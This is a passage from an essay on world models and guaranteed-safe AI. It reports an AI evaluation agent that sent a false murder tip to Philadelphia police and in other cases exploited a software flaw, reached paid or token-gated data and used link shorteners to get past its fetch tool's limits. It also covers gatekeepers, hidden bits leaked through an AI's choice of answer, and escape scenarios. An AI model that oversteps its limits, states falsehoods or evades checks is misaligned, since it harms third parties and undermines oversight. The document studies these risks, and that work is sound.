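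Representing every person in a model has turned out to be easier than predicting what they will do. The most thorough test of prediction so far came from COVID-19, although most of the models tested used totals for states or counties rather than representing individuals. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared forecasts from 27 models with the deaths that followed. A third of the models did no better than a baseline that carried the latest weekly figure forward. Errors were three to five times as large 20 weeks ahead as one week ahead. Combining the forecasts of many groups gave the most consistently accurate results.

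In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) compared an agent-based model of Austria's economy with much smaller models. The agents are households, firms, banks and a government, and official statistics determine what each sector buys from the others. Austria has about nine million people and several hundred thousand firms, so a full-scale version has nearly ten million agents. Poledna and colleagues tested forecasts up to three years ahead against data they had not used to fit the model. They concluded that the model could compete with the standard benchmarks, one of which extrapolates from past correlations among a handful of national totals.

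All that detail produced forecasts of growth and inflation that were roughly as good as those from a few equations. The agent-based model can also be used to estimate things the small one can't, such as which industries lose most from a flood. The benchmarks themselves are not very accurate. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. Forecasters usually expected a recession year to be worse than average, but they greatly underestimated how bad it would be until the year was almost over.

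### A false tip to the police

All these simulations have a defined subject, such as influenza or the Austrian economy, whereas the actions of an AI agent that can use the web are not limited to a defined subject.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and falsely claimed to have seen someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic had set it to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

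The police website marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to the homicide investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

To foresee this outcome, a world model would have needed at least the following variables.

| Variable | Its value in this case |
|---|---|
| Which page the evaluation picks | a police page, picked at random |
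| Whether the form reaches a real organisation | yes |
| What the organisation uses the form for | tips about unsolved murders |
| Whether the submitted statement is true | no |
| Whether the spam filter stops it | yes, for reasons the police did not explain |
| What investigators do with a tip that gets through | did not arise |
| How soon anyone at Anthropic notices | after 72 days |
| How the police and the city respond | public criticism and a demand for better safeguards |

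The problem was larger than eight rows suggest. The first row covers every page the evaluation could have picked, each with its own owner and purpose. The fifth depends on the rules of a filter that Anthropic did not run. The sixth is about the judgement of particular detectives. The list is also easy to write now that the event has happened. Before 18 July, someone making such a list for randomly selected pages would have had no particular reason to include the handling of murder tips in Philadelphia.

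The case shows how much a model must contain to tell harmful form submissions from harmless ones. It does not show that safety requires predicting everything, because Anthropic could have prevented this tip by prohibiting form submissions, without modeling any of these variables.

The tip was one of several cases, which Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups into four categories: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of these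 actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact, but it still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Without the live web, the evaluations can affect far fewer outside systems, so a model of their consequences can be smaller. However, the agent can no longer do anything useful on a live website.

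### The gap by variables, horizon and dynamics

The table below compares these models with the power grid that CORA verified in the 2026 competition, which had 15 state variables and a horizon of five seconds. The figures rest on rough assumptions. The models have ten state variables per grid point for the weather, six per atom (three for position and three for velocity), one per person in the epidemic (the stage of infection), and ten per agent in the economy. The horizon is ten years for the body, as an example of the "years" in the critics' comparison, and 30 years for the fine-grid atmosphere, a usual period for climate averages.

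| Model | Variables | Multiple of 15 | Horizon | Multiple of 5 seconds | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global weather, 9 km grid | 9 × 10⁹ | 6 × 10⁸ | 10 days | 170,000 | nonlinear and chaotic, main equations known |
| Global atmosphere, 1.25 km grid | 3 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 30 years, averages only | 190 million | as above |
| Minimal cell, atom by atom | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁸ | 2 hours | 1,440 | nonlinear, forces known approximately |
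| Human body, one number per cell | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 2.4 × 10¹² | 10 years | 63 million | mostly unknown |
| Human body, atom by atom | 4 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 10 years | 63 million | nonlinear, forces known approximately |
| Influenza in the United States | 2.8 × 10⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁷ | 180 days | 3.1 million | random, with assumed rules of behaviour |
| Austrian economy | 10⁸ | 7 × 10⁶ | 3 years | 19 million | nonlinear, with assumed rules of behaviour |
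| The false tip | no complete list | unknown | 72 days | 1.2 million | mostly unknown |

The model's size depends more on its level of detail than on its subject. Two of the rows describe the same body over the same ten years, yet one has 10¹⁵ times as many variables as the other. Any single figure for the gap therefore depends on an assumption about how finely the world model must represent the world. People disagree about whether a useful guarantee needs detail on anything like this scale.

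Compared with the billion-variable linear block, however, the weather model is only nine times as large, and the epidemic and economic models are smaller. Combining the three would give about 9.4 billion variables, not much more than the weather model alone, because the numbers of variables add rather than multiply. The combined model would still need equations connecting its parts, such as equations for how a heatwave changes the number of people who stay at home, and how that changes both infections and spending.

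The horizon column exaggerates the gap in one respect, because a power grid changes far more in the five seconds after a fault than an economy does in the same time. The horizons are modest when counted in steps. The European Centre's model advances 450 seconds at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps. The epidemic model takes 360 steps, and the economic model, which advances a quarter of a year at a time, takes 12. By comparison, the verified brake controller in the competition acts 1,001 times.

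The number of steps in a simulation determines how much work a single run takes, but it is a poor guide to how wide the set of possible results becomes. Each step in the brake problem adds little uncertainty because the controller keeps correcting the motor. In a ten-day weather forecast, small differences grow until they determine where the storms are. A sound reachable set for the tenth day would have to contain nearly every kind of weather that the season allows.

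### What more computing power would not supply

A world model can fall short because it has more variables than a verifier can handle, because nobody knows some of its equations, or because it leaves out something that matters. Only the number of variables can be measured in orders of magnitude, and the other two problems would remain even on a computer of unlimited speed.

Weather comes closest to being a problem of too many variables alone. If verified nonlinear models started to grow as fast as the linear ones have since 2011, about a thousandfold in 15 years, they would go from 15 variables to nine billion in about 44 years. This calculation is only illustrative, because nonlinear models have shown no such growth and better methods could change the pace in either direction. But it does show that people can measure progress on this shortfall and estimate how much is left.

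Measurement is another problem, because a verifier needs a reasonably narrow range for the starting value of every variable. Weather forecasters can draw on satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations, but nobody has comparable instruments for measuring the contents of a living person's cells or what millions of people believe today.

The model would need equations that are still unknown, at a scale where a computer could use them. Physicists already have a well-tested theory of ordinary matter, and few if any important equations are missing for matter made of electrons and atomic nuclei. But the computation needed to solve those equations exactly grows exponentially with the number of particles, so the theory does not give a usable model of a cell, let alone a person.

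The minimal bacterium is a good example because biologists know it so thoroughly. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (2019) maps its chemistry, and annotation or experiment supports 98 per cent of the enzyme reactions in the map. Even so, the functions of 30 genes the cell needs to survive were unclear. The researchers also compared the model's predictions of which genes are essential with experiments in which they disrupted genes. The correlation coefficient was 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

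Biologists have since filled in much of what was missing. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* (2023), a review, reports that researchers have assigned functions to all 452 protein-coding genes, using evidence such as evolutionary comparison and predicted protein structures. But to write a differential equation for a protein that probably carries a certain substance through the membrane, researchers also need to know how fast it does so under all conditions.

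A system with very few variables can still be hard to model if its equations are unknown. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 nerve cells, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. For decades, nobody could predict the worm's behaviour from the map, because it does not show how strongly each connection acts or how chemical signals alter it. The worm's nervous system has about 20 times as many variables as the verified power grid, but far fewer than the linear models that tools handle in seconds.

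The equations that describe people's behaviour may also change while the model is in use. If a government publishes a forecast of a severe epidemic, people stay at home and the epidemic is milder than forecast. A modeller can add a rule for how people react to forecasts, but their reaction depends on whether they trust the government, which may depend on how its last forecast turned out. Poledna and colleagues gave their agents simple rules of thumb, such as basing expected growth on recent growth. These rules work reasonably well in ordinary years, but nobody has shown that they work when conditions change suddenly.

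A model can partly compensate for missing equations with nondeterminism, by allowing a range of possible responses, as it does for the pilots in the collision-avoidance problem. But someone still has to justify that range, and a range wide enough to be certain of including the real response may include almost anything.

A model can leave out a variable that matters because nobody thought to include it. In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley inhaled a new refrigerant, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Those were the dangers that mattered with the refrigerants of the time, and a safety specification written that year would have covered them. A verifier could have proved the gas safe in a correct model of a kitchen, but that model would not have included the ozone layer. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked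 out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight releases their chlorine, which destroys ozone.

Economists had a similar problem in 2008, when many of the models that central banks used for forecasting had little or no representation of banks and so could not simulate a banking crisis. If Anthropic's engineers had modelled their fetch tool as a list of addresses that Claude could and could not reach, the model would have been wrong as soon as Claude used a link-shortening service, because a short link can lead to an address that is not on the list.

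Modellers usually notice a missing equation, because they have a quantity and don't know what it equals. But omitting a variable produces no error message, and it makes the model smaller and the proof easier. A runtime monitor may not catch the omission either, since it doesn't observe quantities that nobody listed. With CFCs, it took 44 years for anyone to identify the missing variable.

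## The case that the gap cannot be closed

Some sceptics of guaranteed-safe AI think nobody will soon prove that open-ended AI action is safe. Others think the proofs would not be worth producing, and a few argue that such proofs are impossible. An argument for one of these claims does not establish the other two.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, answers critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The two most substantive critiques Ammann knows of are a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library. Dickson argues mainly about the near term. He expects no strong guarantees against the major AI threats and doubts that AI will help in time, but he does not try to show that such guarantees are impossible. In the talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says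 he likes formal verification and wants it as one approach among several, but thinks many papers over-claim.

### A proof covers only the model

Dickson starts from what Lee calls the Kopetz principle. Proofs are about symbols, so their guarantees apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check the design of its landing computer for internal errors, but the proof did not cover the physical landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis that Dickson cites, software faults account for about a fifth of the risk, so removing all of them would still leave about four-fifths of it.

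To prove that a model matches the world, an engineer would need a second mathematical description of the world to compare it with, and the same doubt would apply to that description. In this strict sense the claim is "never", and Ammann accepts it. But it applies equally to bridges and aircraft, which people rely on every day. What matters in practice is how likely the model is to be wrong in a way that affects safety. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most ε if the world model is right. Then

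P(harm) ≤ ε + P(the world model is wrong)

If ε is one in a billion but there is a one in a hundred chance that the model leaves out something important, the bound on the total risk is still about one in a hundred. Lowering that bound requires better evidence about the model rather than a better proof.

Hatfield-Dodds puts this objection more plainly: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather people spent that time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not happen. Ammann replies that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit, so other people can check them.

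The comparison with bridges is also less reassuring than it looks. Design rules for bridges work because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably design one that satisfied every rule and still fell, by looking for conditions the rules don't cover. An AI system that searches for the best plan could find similar gaps in its world model without any intention of causing harm. Suppose the model is right about all but ten of a million possible plans, and those ten look unusually good because the model leaves out the harm they would do. A plan picked at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of the ten, but a search for the best-looking plan is almost certain to pick one.

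Dickson also describes advocates as promising failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe objected that guaranteed-safe AI aims for a proven bound on the probability of failure, which need not be zero. Dickson answered that for the most serious threats the bound would have to be very close to zero anyway. A DNA synthesis machine with a 1% bound on each order could make up to ten dangerous sequences per 1,000 orders on average. If the bounds for each order are added together, each would have to be 1 in 100,000 to keep the risk of any dangerous sequence in 1,000 orders to at most 1%.

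### Starting conditions

Even correct equations need data about initial conditions. Dickson points to how little of the human brain researchers have mapped. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone cannot establish whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring such facts from observations, with cautious allowances for uncertainty. Dickson replies that collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model, and that acknowledging the problem in a footnote does not solve it.

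According to Ammann, only a deterministic model needs complete starting data. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if no one knows the exact current temperature. In the cruise-control problem, the lead car could likewise start anywhere within a 20-metre stretch of road.

This reply shows that a guarantee does not require exact measurement, but a guarantee still requires a range that is true for everyone the specification protects. Suppose an AI system plans meals, and the specification prohibits any meal that could kill the diner. A model that covers all possible diners has to include people with severe peanut allergies, so the verifier rejects every dish that contains peanuts. To approve one for a particular diner, somebody has to find out whether that diner is allergic. A single question may be enough, but the modellers must already know that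 peanut allergies exist.

The starting data must also be more precise where small differences grow, as they do in the weather. Dickson's "not soon" is therefore most convincing for guarantees that depend on the detailed state of particular bodies or minds over long periods. For other guarantees, the necessary measurements may be easy to make, although critics also expect many of the resulting bounds to be vacuous.

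### Harm to systems that nobody has listed

In the debate over Dickson's essay, one commenter who is enthusiastic about verified software doubts that engineers could prove a program harmless to everything outside it, even though they may eventually be able to prove that it meets its specification for every input. For example, the program might send a series of ordinary, valid requests to an internet server running an old version of the MySQL database software. Those requests could trigger an undiscovered flaw in MySQL and cause the database to fail.

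A proof that the program works has to cover one known piece of code and all its possible inputs. To prove that the program harms nothing else, the verifier would also need the code of every system it might affect, and the proof would have to account for those systems' undiscovered flaws. Everything in this example is software, so someone could in principle know the environment down to the last bit. Nobody has a comparable description of a living body. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was a similar case, because the form submission was technically valid and the harm came from what the police used it for.

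Designers can avoid the problem, but each way has a drawback. They can let the program contact only servers whose software they have verified, which rules out most of the internet. They can write the specification so that any valid request counts as acceptable, which makes the program's behavior much easier to verify, but then the guarantee no longer covers the damage to the database. Or they can have the model allow an unknown server to react in any way, in which case no request counts as safe.

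If an AI system is free to contact unlisted systems, this argument comes close to showing that the gap can never be closed, because a proof cannot use facts that nobody has supplied. If designers let the AI system contact only listed systems, the objection becomes about how much verification those systems need and how much useful work the AI system can still do.

### Whether the machine matches the proof

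A proof about a DNA synthesis machine applies to its design, and Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the physical machine matches that design, with no manufacturing defects or secret backdoor. The buyer would need the full specifications and might have to take the machine apart, and giving people that access would create new security risks. Users of an online chatbot are in a worse position, because they cannot see which program on a distant server produced the text.

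According to Dalrymple and colleagues, one advantage of proof certificates is that people can check them with minimal trust in one another. Dickson expects that guarantees about real machines would instead need intensive, continuous inspections, and that the leading AI companies would probably not agree to them. This objection is about cost and politics, and it does not show that inspection is impossible.

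Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication. In a common arrangement, a chip holds a secret key, computes a short fingerprint of the program it is running, and signs the fingerprint with the key. The user compares this fingerprint with the fingerprint of the program the proof describes. If someone has changed even one character of the program, the fingerprints will almost certainly differ.

A valid signature shows only that something with the key produced it, so an attacker who extracts the key can sign anything. Ammann therefore adds that people must be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, has suggested chips that erase their keys when sensors detect an intrusion. Whether those sensors work is again a fact about a physical object, but inspectors could concentrate on one chip design and the factories that make it instead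 of examining every part of every machine.

### Neural networks too large to verify

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that AI models are far too large to verify. Even a very small model has a few billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified had 300 neurons each.

A verifier also cannot safely simplify the arithmetic by treating a computer's floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order in which the program adds the terms. A proof that ignores this rounding may not apply to the network that actually runs.

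Ammann largely agrees about the weights, but replies that guaranteed-safe AI does not need proofs about them. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro describes the alternative, a gatekeeper between the AI system and the world. The AI system submits a proposed action together with a proof that the action meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks each step and lets the action through only if every step is valid. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. A correct checker rejects every false proof, so it doesn't matter how the network found the proof or whether it was trying to deceive anyone.

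A gatekeeper leaves the AI system some freedom to choose among acceptable answers. If 1,024 different delivery schedules meet the specification, the AI system can convey ten bits of hidden information through its choice of schedule. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. But many useful tasks have more than one good answer, so designers would have to add conditions until only one was left, or accept a limited leak.

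The gatekeeper is a good answer to the objection about weights, but it also makes the designers more dependent on the world model. If a harmful plan is safe according to the model, the proof is still valid and the gatekeeper lets the plan through.

### What undecidability rules out

Some results in the theory of computation do prove that something is impossible. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial question about what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written.

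*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) applied this to AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, explains the argument with a two-line program. The first line runs some other, harmless program. The second line does something unsafe, but it runs only if the other program stops. A checker that could always tell whether such programs are safe could solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

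Several recent papers build on these theorems. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that every non-trivial alignment property is undecidable for an AI system that can run any program. This does not apply to properties of the system's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, because a checker can count them. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches the related result that no finite verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every acceptable case of arbitrarily high complexity.

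*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further and infers that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. Undecidability alone does not support that conclusion, because it rules out a single method that works for every program but does not make any particular program unpredictable. CSER gives the counterexample of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes.

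*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) works out more exactly what a gatekeeper can and cannot confirm. The gatekeeper may read a program's code and run it for any length of time, but it must base every verdict on evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

| Rule | Can it confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | yes | no |
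| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | no | no |
| Eventually answer every request | no | no |

A gatekeeper can catch any program that performs a forbidden action by running it until it does so, but a program that has behaved well for an hour may still perform the action in the next second. To check the rule about secrets, the gatekeeper compares the program's outputs for two different secrets. Outputs that have matched so far may differ later, and when an output stops growing, the program may have finished or may just be slow. Similarly, an unanswered request may still get an answer, and answering one request does not guarantee an answer to the next.

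Pérez-Acle gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A short program tests the even numbers in order and performs the forbidden action if it finds an exception. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any practical test, but nobody can certify it as safe without proving the conjecture.

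A time limit makes all three rules decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the limit. No checker that is always right can be much faster than that on every program. To defeat a faster one, a programmer can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and uses the remaining time to do the opposite of the verdict, performing the forbidden action if the verdict is "safe". The finite memory of real computers is little help in the worst case, because a machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states.

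Such cases seem to be rare unless somebody constructs them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but every test of 128 steps or more caught all the unsafe programs, regardless of length. However, a capable AI system might write the kind of program that random sampling almost never produces.

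The gatekeeper can still approve the programs it can prove safe and refuse the rest, as the program that checks Linux kernel extensions does. Undecidability then forces it to refuse some harmless programs but not to approve harmful ones. The theorem also assumes that someone has already specified the forbidden action, which Pérez-Acle calls "a specified event, not a model of harm".

### Safe, trusted and as capable as people

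*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once, as the paper defines these terms. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

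In the simplest version of the proof, a system A checks whether programs always stop, and A always returns an answer. A program G runs A on G's own code. If A returns "stops", G loops forever. If A returns anything else, G stops.

If A answered "stops", the answer would be false, so a safe A never gives that answer, and G does stop. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and be certain that G stops, but A cannot give that answer. A human can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI by this definition. A programmer could build an improved system that gives the right answer about G, but the same method would produce a new program on which the improved system fails.

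Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to questions with a time limit and to systems that state probabilities. When the question is whether a program stops within T steps, there is a program for which a safe system must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps itself, although a person can settle the question with a short proof. The systems that state probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.25. For any such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99, but the system never gives an answer about it.

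These theorems rule out a goal that guaranteed-safe AI does not need to achieve. "Safe" here means truthful, and the proof does not involve physical or social harm. A verifier that answers "don't know" about G is still safe, and a gatekeeper can refuse to run G. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that programs like G, which call the AI system judging them, may not be far-fetched once AI systems have general abilities.

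### Designed systems in a world that nobody designed

The usual reply to undecidability is that engineers can choose which systems to build. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, as CSER notes, but Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers can write a program to be easy to verify and leave out the ability to run arbitrary code. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, agree that no general procedure can check an arbitrary AI model. They propose building AI systems from a finite set of operations already proved aligned, and forcing every run to end.

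Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicitly written software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. The gatekeeper avoids part of this objection, because the AI system making the proposals can be an ordinary neural network. The freedom to choose a verifiable design is a convincing answer to undecidability.

An engineer can reject a program that is too hard to verify, but cannot reject parts of the environment, such as the human immune system or a stranger's web server. A proof that an AI system produces only approved outputs does not establish what those outputs will cause. CSER concedes that complex programs may have unintended consequences even if nothing makes them unpredictable in principle. For bodies and markets, unknown equations and missing variables are bigger obstacles than undecidability.

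People designed some of the environment, including power grids, supply chains and computer chips. Ammann recommends guaranteed-safe AI for systems like these, which scientists understand well and which are not dominated by chaotic dynamics, but considers it less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do, and not promising for chatbots. In a comment on the essay, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing whether the approach is feasible, but about current or near-future AI in general when explaining why it matters.

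Another commenter asked how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. One suggestion was to assume that a message below a certain number of bits cannot harm its reader, but the commenter who made it admitted that nobody knows what that number should be. Sound abstractions of physical laws also "remain challenging to construct", according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists them as a research goal.

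Good design can reduce what has to be proved about a DNA synthesis machine, but it cannot determine which sequences are safe. Max Tegmark and Omohundro proposed machines that would not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each DNA sequence is safe for humans, and estimated that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that the machine would only have to check each order against a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board. Engineers design the machine, so they can try to prove that it never makes anything else. The board would still have to judge whether each sequence is safe, and until it did, the machine would refuse every new sequence, including the harmless ones.

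## The case that the gap does not have to be closed

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI reply that a safety proof does not need a complete model of the world. It can rest on a sound overapproximation, as the calculation for the two cars does. Modellers can then leave out a great deal of detail, provided that every resulting error is on the cautious side.

Ammann applies this to viruses. Critics thought that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating a human body. Ammann accepts that predicting how often a patient will cough would take an impossible amount of measurement and computation. But to guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. A coronavirus has about 29 proteins and human cells carry roughly 2,900 kinds of surface protein, so there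 would be about 84,000 pairs to check, each in a tiny patch of membrane. The check would also reject useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

In 2025 Ammann thought this was still too hard in several ways. The list of ways into a cell would also have to be complete. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model that included the proteins but not the sugars could wrongly classify influenza as harmless.

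How much a modeller can leave out depends on what can affect the quantities in the specification. An engineer can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate. It is harder to decide what to leave out for a rule like "do not cause a bank run", because almost anything depositors read could matter. For this reason, one critic in the online debate doubts that modelling only the safety-relevant variables saves much work.

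### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded, regardless of how likely it is to succeed. In the table below, a causal model is one that describes what causes what, with probabilities attached.

| Level | World model | What users have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | That the world resembles the training data |
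| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions in situations nobody has tested |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | That it gives enough weight to the right model |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps drafted by AI, that human experts audit in full | The experts' judgement |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The laws of physics and the starting data |
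| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing about the world |

Neither Level 0 nor Level 5 uses a world model. At Level 0, the designers rely on assumptions that nobody has written down. At Level 5, the proof needs no assumptions about the world, so it can only establish properties that hold in every possible world. Such a proof can show that a program never outputs a certain password, but not that an action is harmless, because every action is harmful in some possible world. Even ringing a doorbell would be harmful if the doorbell were wired to a bomb. As Dalrymple and colleagues say, without a world model a verifier can relate a system's inputs to its outputs, but not to what those outputs cause.

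Designers can mix levels within one system. For a self-driving car, they might prove facts about the braking software at Level 5, model the brakes and tyres at Level 4, and use audited models of traffic at Level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest Level 5 for sensors and accept weaker models for social phenomena. The sensor example is puzzling because a sensor's reading depends on physics as well as software. A proof that the car never hits anyone is only as reliable as the weakest model it uses, so a car with perfect brakes could still hit a cyclist if the traffic model leaves cyclists out.

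People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. They instead propose a nondeterministic model that permits a set of behaviours for each person.

Engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft and car controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues think writing them by hand may be impossible for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, and suggest having language models write the world model as a program instead. They expect the result to reach Level 2 or 3, or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it.

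*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) shows why the audit matters. Language models wrote 135 models of games, of which 134 passed a mechanical validity check but only 28 exactly matched the reference model. The average score for matching structure was 0.366 out of 1. The comparison is somewhat harsh because it also penalises valid models that use a different level of detail. For games, the language models tended to invent structure. For open-ended situations, most of them left out structure, which is the more dangerous mistake in a model that has to err on the side of caution.

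### Putting the uncertainty into the model

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee is weaker where knowledge is poor.

Suppose a hospital has a 0.1% to 2% chance of losing mains power on a given day, and its backup generator has a 1% to 5% chance of being out of order. If the two failures are independent, a verifier can multiply the worst values and conclude that the risk of a blackout is at most 0.1%. If a flood could cause both, the verifier can drop the assumption of independence, and the bound rises to 2%. Both bounds are sound under their assumptions, and neither requires choosing a single probability for either failure.

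The model itself may also be wrong. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a verifier has proved an AI system safe in that model for n steps, then the system is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million and the system acts once a second, the guarantee is about 92% for a day but about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for a year, which guarantees almost nothing. A guarantee of 99.9% for a year needs an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. To support that figure by observation alone, at the usual 95% confidence, engineers would need about 3,000 years of operation under unchanged conditions without a modelling error, or one year on 3,000 machines.

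The formula makes the guarantee sensitive to the quality of the model, as promised in the reply, but someone still has to justify ε. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, is a sympathetic account of an earlier plan by Dalrymple. Kolly and Segerie say that such methods help with known unknowns to which it is hard to assign probabilities, but concede that the methods do not solve the problem of facts nobody has thought of.

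### What a dangerous AI system would have to know

In many of the worst scenarios, an AI system escapes human control by reliably carrying out complicated plans. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can do that, accurate enough world models must be possible.

There is now a theorem that partly supports them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can achieve many different goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They prove that the agent's choices determine a model of its environment. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, the model's estimate satisfies

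|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof extracts these estimates by offering the agent choices. For example, the agent might have to bet on whether an action will work more than 30 times in 100 tries, or at most 30. An observer can change the number until the agent switches sides, and so learn roughly how likely the action is to work without looking inside the agent.

The bound is useful for common events but poor for rare ones. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the extracted model's estimate for an event with a probability of one half is within about 7 percentage points of the true value. For an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the permitted error is about 15 times the probability itself, so the model could omit the event. Richens and colleagues point out that agents need not learn such unlikely transitions, but a safety specification may be mainly about them.

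The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of a finite environment whose rules never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. Every change in such an environment can be reversed, which rules out death and most other catastrophes. The experiments used an environment with 20 states and five actions. The method recovered it with a low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's conditions may be stricter than necessary.

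Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, emphasises that the agent has to do well on every goal in a sufficiently rich family. An agent may succeed at a single task without making predictions, because some simple tasks only require repeating the same action. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need a world model.

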